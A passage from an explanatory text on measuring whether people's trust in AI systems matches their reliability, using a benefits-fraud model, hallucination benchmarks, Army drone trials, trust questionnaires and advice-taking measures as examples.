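Evidence of a system's reliability also has to come from conditions similar to the user's. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company later changed the figure, explaining that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the software around it and the test run. Within days, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the testing company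 Artificial Analysis, put the same model's rate at 51 percent. Variation of a few points cannot explain that gap, so the two companies almost certainly asked different questions or counted failures differently. A user needs to know which test is more like her own work.

A third choice is what to compare the system with. If 15 percent of a model's flags are right, it does worse than an investigator whose hunches are right 30 percent of the time, but far better than picking files at random when one file in a hundred contains fraud. The fair comparison is with what the operator would achieve without the system in the time she actually has.

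Finally, some errors do more harm than others. Missing a fraud costs the office money, while a wrong accusation can leave a family without its income. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore deserve very different levels of trust if one mostly misses fraud and the other mostly accuses people wrongly.

### Accurate on claims, wrong on flags

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones.

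| Claims | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 94,950 claims, or 95 percent, but only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 percent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more flags than catching a large share of the fraud. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since software that never flagged anything would be right about 99 percent of claims and catch no fraud.

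The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. A vendor who tested the model on files that investigators already thought suspicious could report that figure in good faith, but it would be far too high for an office that screens everybody.

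The caseworker should therefore expect about 15 percent of flags to be right. A flag is a good reason to look at a file, because it raises the chance of fraud from 1 percent to 15, but it falls far short of proving fraud. If she takes the same step on every flag, it will affect 4,950 honest claimants and 900 fraudulent ones, so the step is worthwhile only if it does more than five and a half times as much good in a fraudulent case as harm in an honest one. Comparing the claim with payroll records, which an honest claimant never notices, easily meets that test. Stopping payments at once, as the Dutch authorities did to many parents, would be very hard to justify.

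An honest claimant has a 5 percent chance of being flagged each time the model runs. If the model's errors were independent from year to year, about 40 percent of honest claimants would be flagged at least once in ten annual checks. The real share is probably lower, because a model that scores irregular earnings as risky will tend to flag the same self-employed people several times over those ten years.

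The table gives her some reason to trust that the model usually won't flag her, but no reason to trust a flag as evidence of guilt, since more than five in six flags fall on honest people. Her trust in the office should depend on what staff do after a flag.

An office cannot read these numbers from its own records. Investigating 400 randomly chosen flags would estimate the share of flags that are correct to within about 3.5 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. Missed frauds are much harder to count. There are only 100 among the 94,150 unflagged claims, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. An office that investigates only flagged claims may come to believe that its model catches every fraud.

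### What an average hides

Even the 15 percent is an average. Suppose foreign nationals make up a tenth of claimants and commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else. The model catches 90 percent of fraud in both groups, but it flags 14 percent of honest foreign nationals and 4 percent of other honest claimants. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but only about 6 percent of flags on foreign nationals are right, compared with about 19 percent of flags on other claimants. As with the flags on employees and self-employed people, the average fits neither group, and the caseworker can learn this only if somebody tests each group separately.

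Software updates cause a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the company's overall index. On one coding test it scored 14 points lower, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who trusted the new version as much as the old one for that kind of answer would trust it too much, even though the overall score had risen. A reference therefore applies to only one version, and an office needs to repeat the test on its own cases when its supplier updates the model.

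### Checking the system's stated confidence

Some systems attach a confidence to each output, which could tell an operator which ones to check. That confidence is calibrated if 80 percent of the outputs marked "80 percent" are right, and likewise at every other level. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a system falls short of this. A tester sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of outputs that are right. She then averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its size:

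ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose the benefits office tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about entitlement.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 75% | 20 points | 4.0 |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 500 | 60% | 5 points | 2.5 |

The chatbot's expected calibration error is 8 points. Its mean confidence (69 percent) is only 3 points above its overall accuracy (66 percent), because underconfidence in the low-confidence answers cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. The 8-point average also obscures the worst fault. Answers given with 95 percent confidence are right only 75 percent of the time, and users are most likely to accept these answers unchecked.

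A low error also doesn't prove that the confidence is useful. If the chatbot attached 66 percent to every answer, its error on this test would be zero, but nobody could use the number to tell a good answer from a bad one. The error also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all 1,000 answers, the error in the example falls from 8 points to 3, so a tester should publish the whole table. The test doesn't measure whether showing the confidence to users improves their decisions.

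### How often models guess

A chatbot that states no confidence can still signal doubt by declining to answer. How far its answers can be trusted then depends on how often it answers when it should have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with questions on business, law, health, software and other subjects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each of the 3,000 questions and answers in its own words, without tools such as web search.

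The company's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, then reports 54 percent accuracy and a rate of 88 percent for the same model. Those figures cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100 percent. Under the correct definition, the model was wrong on 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 40 percent of all questions.

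In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An example with two invented models shows what this difference means for a user. The models have those rates, and each gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, leaving partly right answers aside.

| Rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 700 | 12 | 288 | 98% |
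| 59% | 700 | 177 | 123 | 80% |

Someone who has used the first model for months has correctly learned that it is nearly always right when it answers. If her employer switches to the second, she will over-trust it by 18 points. She could not tell this from a report that both models are 70 percent accurate.

A model that answers many questions correctly may still guess when it does not know the answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model it had tested, 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8 percent. A model can achieve a low rate by often declining to answer, so the rate is a poor measure of how much it knows. Capable models may guess partly because of how developers have graded them. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong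 answers give models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

Trust may not carry over within a product line either. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, reports that the rate rose from 4 percent for Argon to 11 percent for its successor, Carbon. But Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4 percent at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before answering. A user may not know which setting her employer has chosen.

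The test has limits as a reference. It does not distinguish a guess from a falsehood the model learned in training, although both mislead the user. It also rules out web search, which many chatbots can use, so their rates in ordinary use may be quite different. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the test by removing questions that had become too easy. The rates of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November therefore do not show that the newer model guesses more.

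### Testing the weapon and the soldier together

All these tests examine only the system. The US military has tried to combine such tests with measurements of its operators' trust. In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems. The center was to develop them so that the military could check systems before issuing them to troops.

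Some of the center's work advises developers. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) covers data preparation. A guidebook from April 2025 covers the development and testing of lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it emphasizes both system trustworthiness and operator trust.

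*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Army laboratory pursued both for CaTE. The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire. In one three-week exercise, members of a platoon completed trust questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, and again after each of two rounds of missions. At a live-fire event, 18 soldiers used a drone to drop training rounds on static targets, in three groups that experienced different levels of success. This design resembles Jacovi and colleagues' causal test of warranted trust.

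One event ended when all three drones had broken. At another, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers managed to adjust its aim and finish a round of practice. These failures are useful evidence, because soldiers whose trust stayed high afterwards would not be basing that trust on how the system performed. But Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data and do not report how much trust changed.

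They also had trouble with the questionnaire. When they analysed which answers went together, one cluster of positive questions about trust ran opposite to what they expected. They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly. Without a sound measure of trust, researchers cannot tell whether a soldier trusts the drone too much, even if they have a perfect record of its hits and misses.

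The questionnaire does specify a comparison, because it asks soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks that include giving covering fire, protecting a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill. The tasks that Mezzacappa and colleagues list do not include sparing civilians. A soldier's trust in a drone's ability to hit what he aims it at could be perfectly calibrated even if nobody had measured how often the person he aims it at is a civilian.

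### When there is no settled right answer

Everything so far assumes that someone can eventually tell whether an output was right, but Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions have no such answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures her head. The tool was right about the distance, but that does not settle whether she decided well.

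Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction between small-world and large-world problems from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, someone can list the options and their possible outcomes and can, at least in principle, find out the probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, some of this cannot be known. They argue that calibration suits only small-world problems, because it needs someone who can tell right outputs from wrong ones, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of goals and options. An AI system may itself change the standard by changing what its user wants. They think many experiments avoid the difficulty by turning large-world problems into artificial small-world ones.

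Benk and Sokol also consider a reply from decision theorists. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) judge reliance against the best that a rational person could do, given stated values and probabilities. Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that without such a standard, studies can describe what people did but give no rigorous grounds for saying they should have done otherwise. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once somebody has settled the decision problem, so it excludes the cases of most interest.

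The hiker's case supports the objection less than it seems to. The tool was reliable about distance, but she needed to know about safety in a storm. She trusted it for the wrong task, which Lee and See would call poor functional specificity, and calibration can accommodate that. Benk and Sokol say that nobody can answer which path will avoid a head injury. That is true for one walk, but accident records from a thousand walks could show which path is safer in the rain. Similarly, the 15 percent for fraud flags describes thousands of flags and does not show which claimant lied.

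The decision-theoretic reply doesn't always need exact values either. Staff who disagree about how bad it is to leave an honest family without money can still agree that a quiet payroll check passes the threshold of five and a half to one. They may disagree about a middle course, such as demanding documents within a week. More testing of the model won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much hardship to accept for each fraud caught.

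The objection is stronger when cases do not repeat or the standard for judging them changes. An enemy who learns how targeting software works may change his behaviour, so the software's record in last year's thousand strikes is a poor guide to the next one. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to choose a longer life or fewer side effects may end the conversation with different priorities, so the advice might be bad by her earlier priorities and good by her later ones. Decision theory can be used to assess the advice against either set, but not to determine which set should count.

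Even there, Hullman and colleagues are right that a charge of over-trust needs a stated standard. An evaluator who cannot defend one can still check the factual parts of the advice, such as whether the survival figures were correct and applied to someone the patient's age. For the rest, Benk and Sokol would judge the process, asking whether the patient framed the decision around her goals and chose a sensible strategy for making it. They admit that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury.

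## Measuring trust by asking operators

The Army laboratory that tested armed drones could count hits and misses, but it could not be sure what its trust questionnaire had measured. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. An office can hand out a questionnaire in an afternoon to find out whether its caseworkers trust a fraud model, but interpreting the answers is harder.

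### How researchers build and check a questionnaire

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements or words, called *items*, that people rate on a scale such as 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Designers usually draw the items from theory and older questionnaires. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), for example, describes a first draft with 21 items, seven each on performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See proposed. Averaging several items makes a score depend less on how someone interprets one word.

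Designers then use *factor analysis* to see which answers rise and fall together. If caseworkers who call the model dependable also tend to call it reliable, the two items probably measure the same thing, which is called a *factor*. If answers to the items about deception follow a different pattern, those items may measure a different factor.

Another check is internal consistency. Researchers call this reliability, though it has nothing to do with how reliable the AI system is. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar spreads, it is

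α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.95 for a 12-item scale and 0.97 for a three-item version. By this formula, the average correlation is about 0.61 among the 12 items and 0.92 among the three, which makes the short version close to one question asked three times. A high alpha shows that the answers agree with each other. It does not show that they are about trust.

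To test a trust scale, researchers check whether its scores change when they should. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and driverless cars that performed well or badly. The bad chatbot claimed, among other things, that the sky is brown. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so the scale can detect a difference that large. A benefits office is more likely to compare a model whose flags are right 15 percent of the time with one whose flags are right 20 percent of the time, and the experiment gives little idea whether the scale would detect that smaller difference.

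A questionnaire also has to mean the same thing to each group that takes it. An experienced investigator may agree that she is "wary of the system" because checking is her job, while a recruit may agree because the software frightens him. Analysts check for such differences by testing *measurement invariance* in stages. They test whether the items form the same factors in both groups, then whether each item is as strongly related to its factor in one group as in the other, and then whether people with the same underlying trust give the same answers on average in both groups.

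There is some evidence on the first stage. Wojton, Porter and colleagues found the same two factors among military-affiliated people and civilians when developing the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* reports two factors in a translation of that 12-item scale, as studies of the English version do. Neither result shows that a rating of 5 means the same thing to soldiers as to civilians, or in Chinese as in English.

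### The main instruments

In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Six of them show the range.

| Instrument | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' scale of 2000 | 12 | Distrust (5 items) and trust (7 items) |
| Körber's questionnaire of 2019 | 19 | The system, its developers, familiarity, and automation in general |
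| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 16 or 20 | Reliability, competence and moral qualities |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding of the system and belief in its performance |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 | Confidence, reliability and trust |
| Schaefer's scale of 2016 | 40 or 14 | The percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, friendly and so on |

Jian and colleagues' scale is by far the most common, although its development was unusual. According to the HRI Scale Database's expert review, *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues tested single words and later turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The last of the seven trust items is "I am familiar with the system". If a caseworker's rating on it rises from 1 to 7 during her first year, her average trust rating increases by almost 0.9 points even if her opinion of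 the model has not changed. Using data from six Army studies, Wright, Fiore and colleagues found in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (2024) that this item fits poorly with the others. They suggest rewording it or testing the scale without it.

Körber's questionnaire is more useful for finding out what an operator's trust is based on. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the questionnaire's items, which include "The developers take my well-being seriously" and a warning to be careful with unfamiliar automation. An office can use them to separate trust in the fraud model from trust in its suppliers and from general caution about machines. Averaging all 19 items would hide these distinctions. Körber added two of the items after finishing the statistical analysis, so they lack the statistical support the others have.

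The MDMT (Ullman and Malle, 2019) consists of single words and short phrases, such as "competent" and "sincere". People rate how well each item describes a robot, a program or a person, or mark it "Does Not Fit". Chita-Tegmark et al. (2021) similarly let people mark items in trust questionnaires as not applicable to a robot. Without this option, a caseworker who thinks it makes no sense to call a fraud-detection model sincere still has to choose a number, and the office will read that number as an opinion about the model.

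The 20-item version of the MDMT has five subscales: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that people sorted trust words into roughly these five groups, but that their ratings of an actual agent usually reduce to two factors, performance and morality. The subscales did respond separately in one study, where information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others. But much of the validation used written descriptions of robots, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a measure validated this way may not work reliably when people deal with real robots.

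Some operators dislike items that attribute intentions to software, and the TOAST avoids them. But its two factors can move in opposite directions. A caseworker who learns exactly how the model fails will score higher on understanding and lower on performance, so her total could stay the same while her trust falls.

The Short Trust in Automation Scale is meant for frequent use and consists of three items from Jian and colleagues' scale. One is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the other two cover confidence in the assistant and its perceived reliability. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the scale on people who read about an imaginary assistant. Scores were lower when the assistant performed badly and when it lacked integrity, although none of the items mentions integrity. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the problem is performance or integrity.

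Researchers often change the wording of a scale to suit their system. Scharowski and colleagues, who replaced "system" with "AI", cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so they reversed the five distrust items and combined them with the other seven. This can give the same score to operators with very different views of a system. Suppose a new caseworker averages 3 on the trust items and 2.6 on the distrust items because she has no strong view of the model yet. A colleague who has learned that the model works well for employees and badly for self-employed people averages 5 and 5.4. Both get a combined score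 of 4.

Scharowski and colleagues found that a two-factor model fit people's answers better than a one-factor model, but it met only some of their criteria for a good fit. They wanted RMSEA, a measure of misfit, to be below 0.06. It was 0.103 for the two-factor model and 0.157 for the one-factor model. The two-factor model did meet their standard on two other measures.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in Scharowski and colleagues' data, compared with about −0.95 in Jian and colleagues' data. The two figures are hard to compare because Scharowski and colleagues had people rate systems, while Jian and colleagues had them rate how closely words were related to trust and distrust. The −0.70 figure also combines ratings of good and bad systems, which strengthens the correlation because trust is higher and distrust lower for the good ones. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation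 of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

Some of the apparent separation between trust and distrust may come from the wording, because all the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable. People who skim the unfavourable items, or tend to choose high numbers for everything, would make the two attitudes look more independent than they are. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that trust and distrust also have different emotional associations. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41, and distrust at only −0.17. A habit of choosing high numbers could also produce that asymmetry, since it pushes every correlation upwards.

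Wright and colleagues studied 20 people working with a simulated target-recognition agent. In all four trials, people who thought the agent made more errors had lower trust scores. Distrust scores were significantly related to perceived errors in only one trial. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in the other three.

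Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, while *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* averages all 12 items even though it also found two factors. Reporting separate scores is safer because readers can still combine them.

The scale may also push scores upward. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The fixed order of its items is one possible cause, because people who have just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel committed to a favourable view when they reach the trust items. An office could check this by giving half its staff the favourable items first. A constant upward bias matters little when the office uses the same form to compare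 two versions of a model, but it makes it hard to judge whether an average of 4.5 is high.

### When to ask, and about what

A questionnaire given before operators use a system measures their expectations, and one given afterwards measures a judgement that may not show how their trust changed during use. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that people's trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and then recovered during the same drive, so measuring trust only at the end would have missed the fall.

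Questionnaires that measure trust during work need to be short. In the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants rated their trust on a single slider after each of the 40 trials. Malle and Ullman think one item may be enough if it names the task, for example whether the caseworker trusts the model to pick out claims with incorrect earnings. They have also used a ten-item MDMT for repeated measurements. Longer questionnaires are better suited to before or after a task, when they don't interrupt the work.

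Frequent questions can tire operators and change how they work with the system. Wright and colleagues discarded 101 of 604 completed forms, for reasons that included identical answers to all 12 items and contradictory answers. Of the discarded forms, 95 came from a study that administered the scale 22 times, though some of those 95 were filled in by stand-ins for missing participants.

Operators can rate the system in general or one output at a time. Holthausen, in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, developed a separate measure for trust in a particular driving situation. The choice of measure can affect the results considerably. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in Britain assess an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Each participant saw one of five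 sets of images, which differed in the mistakes the system made. The set they saw explained 6.4 percent of the variation in their ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2 percent of the variation in a general 30-item questionnaire afterwards. An office that suspects its staff trust flags on self-employed people too much should therefore ask about those flags rather than about the system in general.

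### Comparing a score with the system's accuracy

A trust rating can't be compared directly with a model's accuracy. Suppose the caseworker averages 5 out of 7 on the trust items and the model is right 90 percent of the time. Dividing her score by 7 gives 71 percent, and rescaling it so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100 gives 67 percent, but neither figure shows that she trusts the model too little. She was choosing points between "not at all" and "extremely", so she might expect the model to be right 90 percent of the time and average 5, while a colleague with the same expectation averages 6.

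Researchers can still use trust scores to check whether trust follows capability. If caseworkers give an average trust score of 4.9 to flags that are right 90 percent of the time and 4.7 to flags that are right half the time, their trust has poor resolution, meaning it barely changes with accuracy. This holds even if it's unclear how much trust a score of 4.9 represents. Researchers can also change the system's reliability and see whether the scores change. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 publications that compared trust with a system's ability in some way. They conclude that the way researchers measured calibration often limits what the results can show. None of the studies took place in the field.

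Ventura and colleagues rescaled the general questionnaire to run from 0 to 1, then compared it and the ratings of individual predictions with six performance benchmarks, including overall accuracy and the share of cancers the system caught. Average trust in the predictions was close to the accuracy participants had experienced, while the general questionnaire mostly matched the share of cancers caught. Ventura and colleagues suspect these matches may be due to chance. With six benchmarks, an average around 70 percent is likely to fall near one of them.

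A simpler approach is to ask operators how often the system is right, so their answers are in the same units as the test results. An office might ask, "Of the next 20 flags on self-employed claimants, how many will turn out to be right?" If the caseworker says 14 and the model's record suggests 10, her estimate is 20 percentage points too high. The office can also reward accurate estimates, as Ventura and colleagues did with a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. Trust ratings can't be rewarded this way because they have no correct answer.

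The wording of such a question matters because a model can have more than one accuracy figure. The fraud model in the earlier example classified 95 percent of all claims correctly, but only 15 percent of its flags were correct. A caseworker who says the model is "95 percent accurate" may be correctly reporting its accuracy across all claims or badly overestimating the accuracy of its flags. Schaefer's scale also uses percentages, but no test could supply a true figure for some of its items. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists items on how often a robot will be "supportive" or "pleasant".

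An operator's estimate of a system's accuracy measures only part of their trust in it. The caseworker may know exactly how often flags are right and still doubt that the supplier would tell her about a fault. In the skin-lesion study, participants' ratings of trust and accuracy correlated at 0.87, which suggests they hardly distinguished the two. But they gave both ratings for each prediction on the same kind of slider, which probably encouraged similar answers.

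### Interviews and bodily signals

Interviews can reveal reasons for trust or distrust that a score does not capture. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, reports that some participants used explanations of the system's uncertainty to "judge when to trust the system less". A general trust score could not have shown this. An interviewer could also ask a caseworker who reports low trust whether she doubts the model, its supplier or her manager's reasons for buying it. But she may not know what affects her trust, and she may be reluctant to criticise the model to someone her manager has sent. A few interviews also cannot show how common an opinion is among the staff.

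Heart rate, sweating, eye movements and brain activity can be recorded without interrupting the task or relying on what operators can or will report. These measures may show when an operator becomes alarmed, but the cause is hard to identify. A soldier's pulse may rise because he distrusts the drone, is carrying heavy equipment or is under fire. Razin and Alexander say that measuring trust from physiology still needs research, and recommend combining surveys with physiological and behavioural measures.

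### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People who say they trust a system more tend to follow it more, but the relationship is modest. In *Show me the evidence*, stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, and so accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how much people followed it. If both measures were normally distributed, about 64 percent of people with above-average trust would also follow the system more than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. People who reported more trust also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so a high trust score may be an early sign that operators have stopped checking.

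Part of this modest correlation may be between saying that one would rely on the system and doing so, because the questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same results, therefore describes the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people can also appear to follow advice that they already agreed with. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which relates trust after one problem to whether the person accepts the AI's answer on the next one when it contradicts their own. It also reports that a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance in earlier studies.

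Lee's models of the simulated plant accounted for much more of operators' behaviour, but they also included self-confidence and each operator's standing bias. An office that wants to predict who will follow the fraud model should therefore ask caseworkers how well they think they would choose files without it.

Stated trust looks like a much stronger predictor when researchers compare it with stated intentions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports that statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 percent of the variation in whether people intended to use a system. But participants had only read about these systems, and they reported their trust and their intentions in the same survey. The article also notes that people do not always act on their intentions.

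One argument for trust questionnaires is that attitudes affect decisions other than whether to follow the next recommendation. Razin and Alexander argue that trust affects whether people adopt and accept a technology. A caseworker whose manager makes her open every file a model flags will open them whether or not she trusts the model. But her trust may affect what she says when the office asks staff whether to renew the contract, or whether she keeps opening the files once the manager stops checking.

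## Measuring reliance by what people do

People can think less of an adviser and still follow its advice as much as before. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on it. To find out whether its staff follow software too much or too little, an office therefore has to look at their decisions as well as their questionnaire answers.

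Decisions are easy to misread too. If a caseworker looks at a photograph of a payslip, sees that the software has classified it as forged, and rejects it, she may have followed the advice or spotted the forgery herself. Her final decision doesn't show which, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They also see an ethical difference between someone who makes a mistake because of an AI system and someone who would have made it anyway.

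### Answer, advice, answer

The usual solution is to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. Psychologists first used this design, which they call the *judge-advisor system*, to study how people take advice from each other. A "judge" makes the decision after hearing from an "advisor". According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with AI as the advisor surged around 2020. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people answered before seeing the advice.

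*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical procedure. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

Suppose the caseworker uses this method to judge whether each of 100 payslips is genuine. She is right about 60 before she gets any advice, and the software is right about 80.

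| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right at first | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Caseworker wrong at first | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She and the software disagree about 40 payslips. After seeing its advice, she switches to the software's answer on 18 of the 30 payslips that only the software has right, and on 4 of the 10 that only she has right. She never changes an answer that matches the software's. She ends with 74 right answers (50 that both had right, 18 that she corrected and 6 that she kept), 14 more than she had alone but 6 fewer than the software.

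*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures of reliance. The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the system's, which here is 82 percent. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer, which here is 22 of 40, or 55 percent. The agreement rate overstates her dependence on the software because she would have matched it on 60 payslips without seeing its advice.

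Neither measure shows whether she switched in the right cases. If she had adopted the software's answer on 12 of the 30 payslips where only the software was right and on all 10 where only she was right, both rates would have been the same, but she would have ended with 62 right answers instead of 74.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *Weight of advice* measures how far she moves:

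weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the caseworker estimates that the office has overpaid a claimant by £400. The software's estimate is £1,000, and she settles on £550. She has moved £150 of the £600 between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in their work on algorithm appreciation. The appendix to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would give her a weight of 4.

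A high weight is desirable only when the advice is good. If the true overpayment was £450, following the advice moved the caseworker's estimate from £50 off to £100 off. An average weight can also hide differences between people. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half of them adopted it fully and the rest ignored it.

The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the caseworker starts at £990 and ends at £1,020, her weight is 3, and if she starts at exactly £1,000, it is undefined. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore left out cases where the first estimate was less than five units from the advice, and limited all weights to between 0 and 1. That gave a weight of 0.41 for advice from a "personal AI" and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Fitting a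 single weight to the forecasts instead gave 0.55 for the personal AI. Readers who compare weights from two studies should therefore check that both calculated them in the same way. Limiting the weights also removes negative ones, which occur when people move away from the advice and may be a sign of distrust.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed with them. If recruits' first estimates are further from the software's than those of experienced investigators, the recruits may show a lower weight of advice even if they trust the software just as much. An office should therefore compare the two groups on files where their first estimates are similarly far from the software's.

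### Eight combinations and three vocabularies

In a yes-or-no task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes how three schools of research label them. The last column of the table shows how many of the caseworker's 100 payslips fall into each combination.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional school | Appropriateness school | Dominance school | Payslips |
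|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
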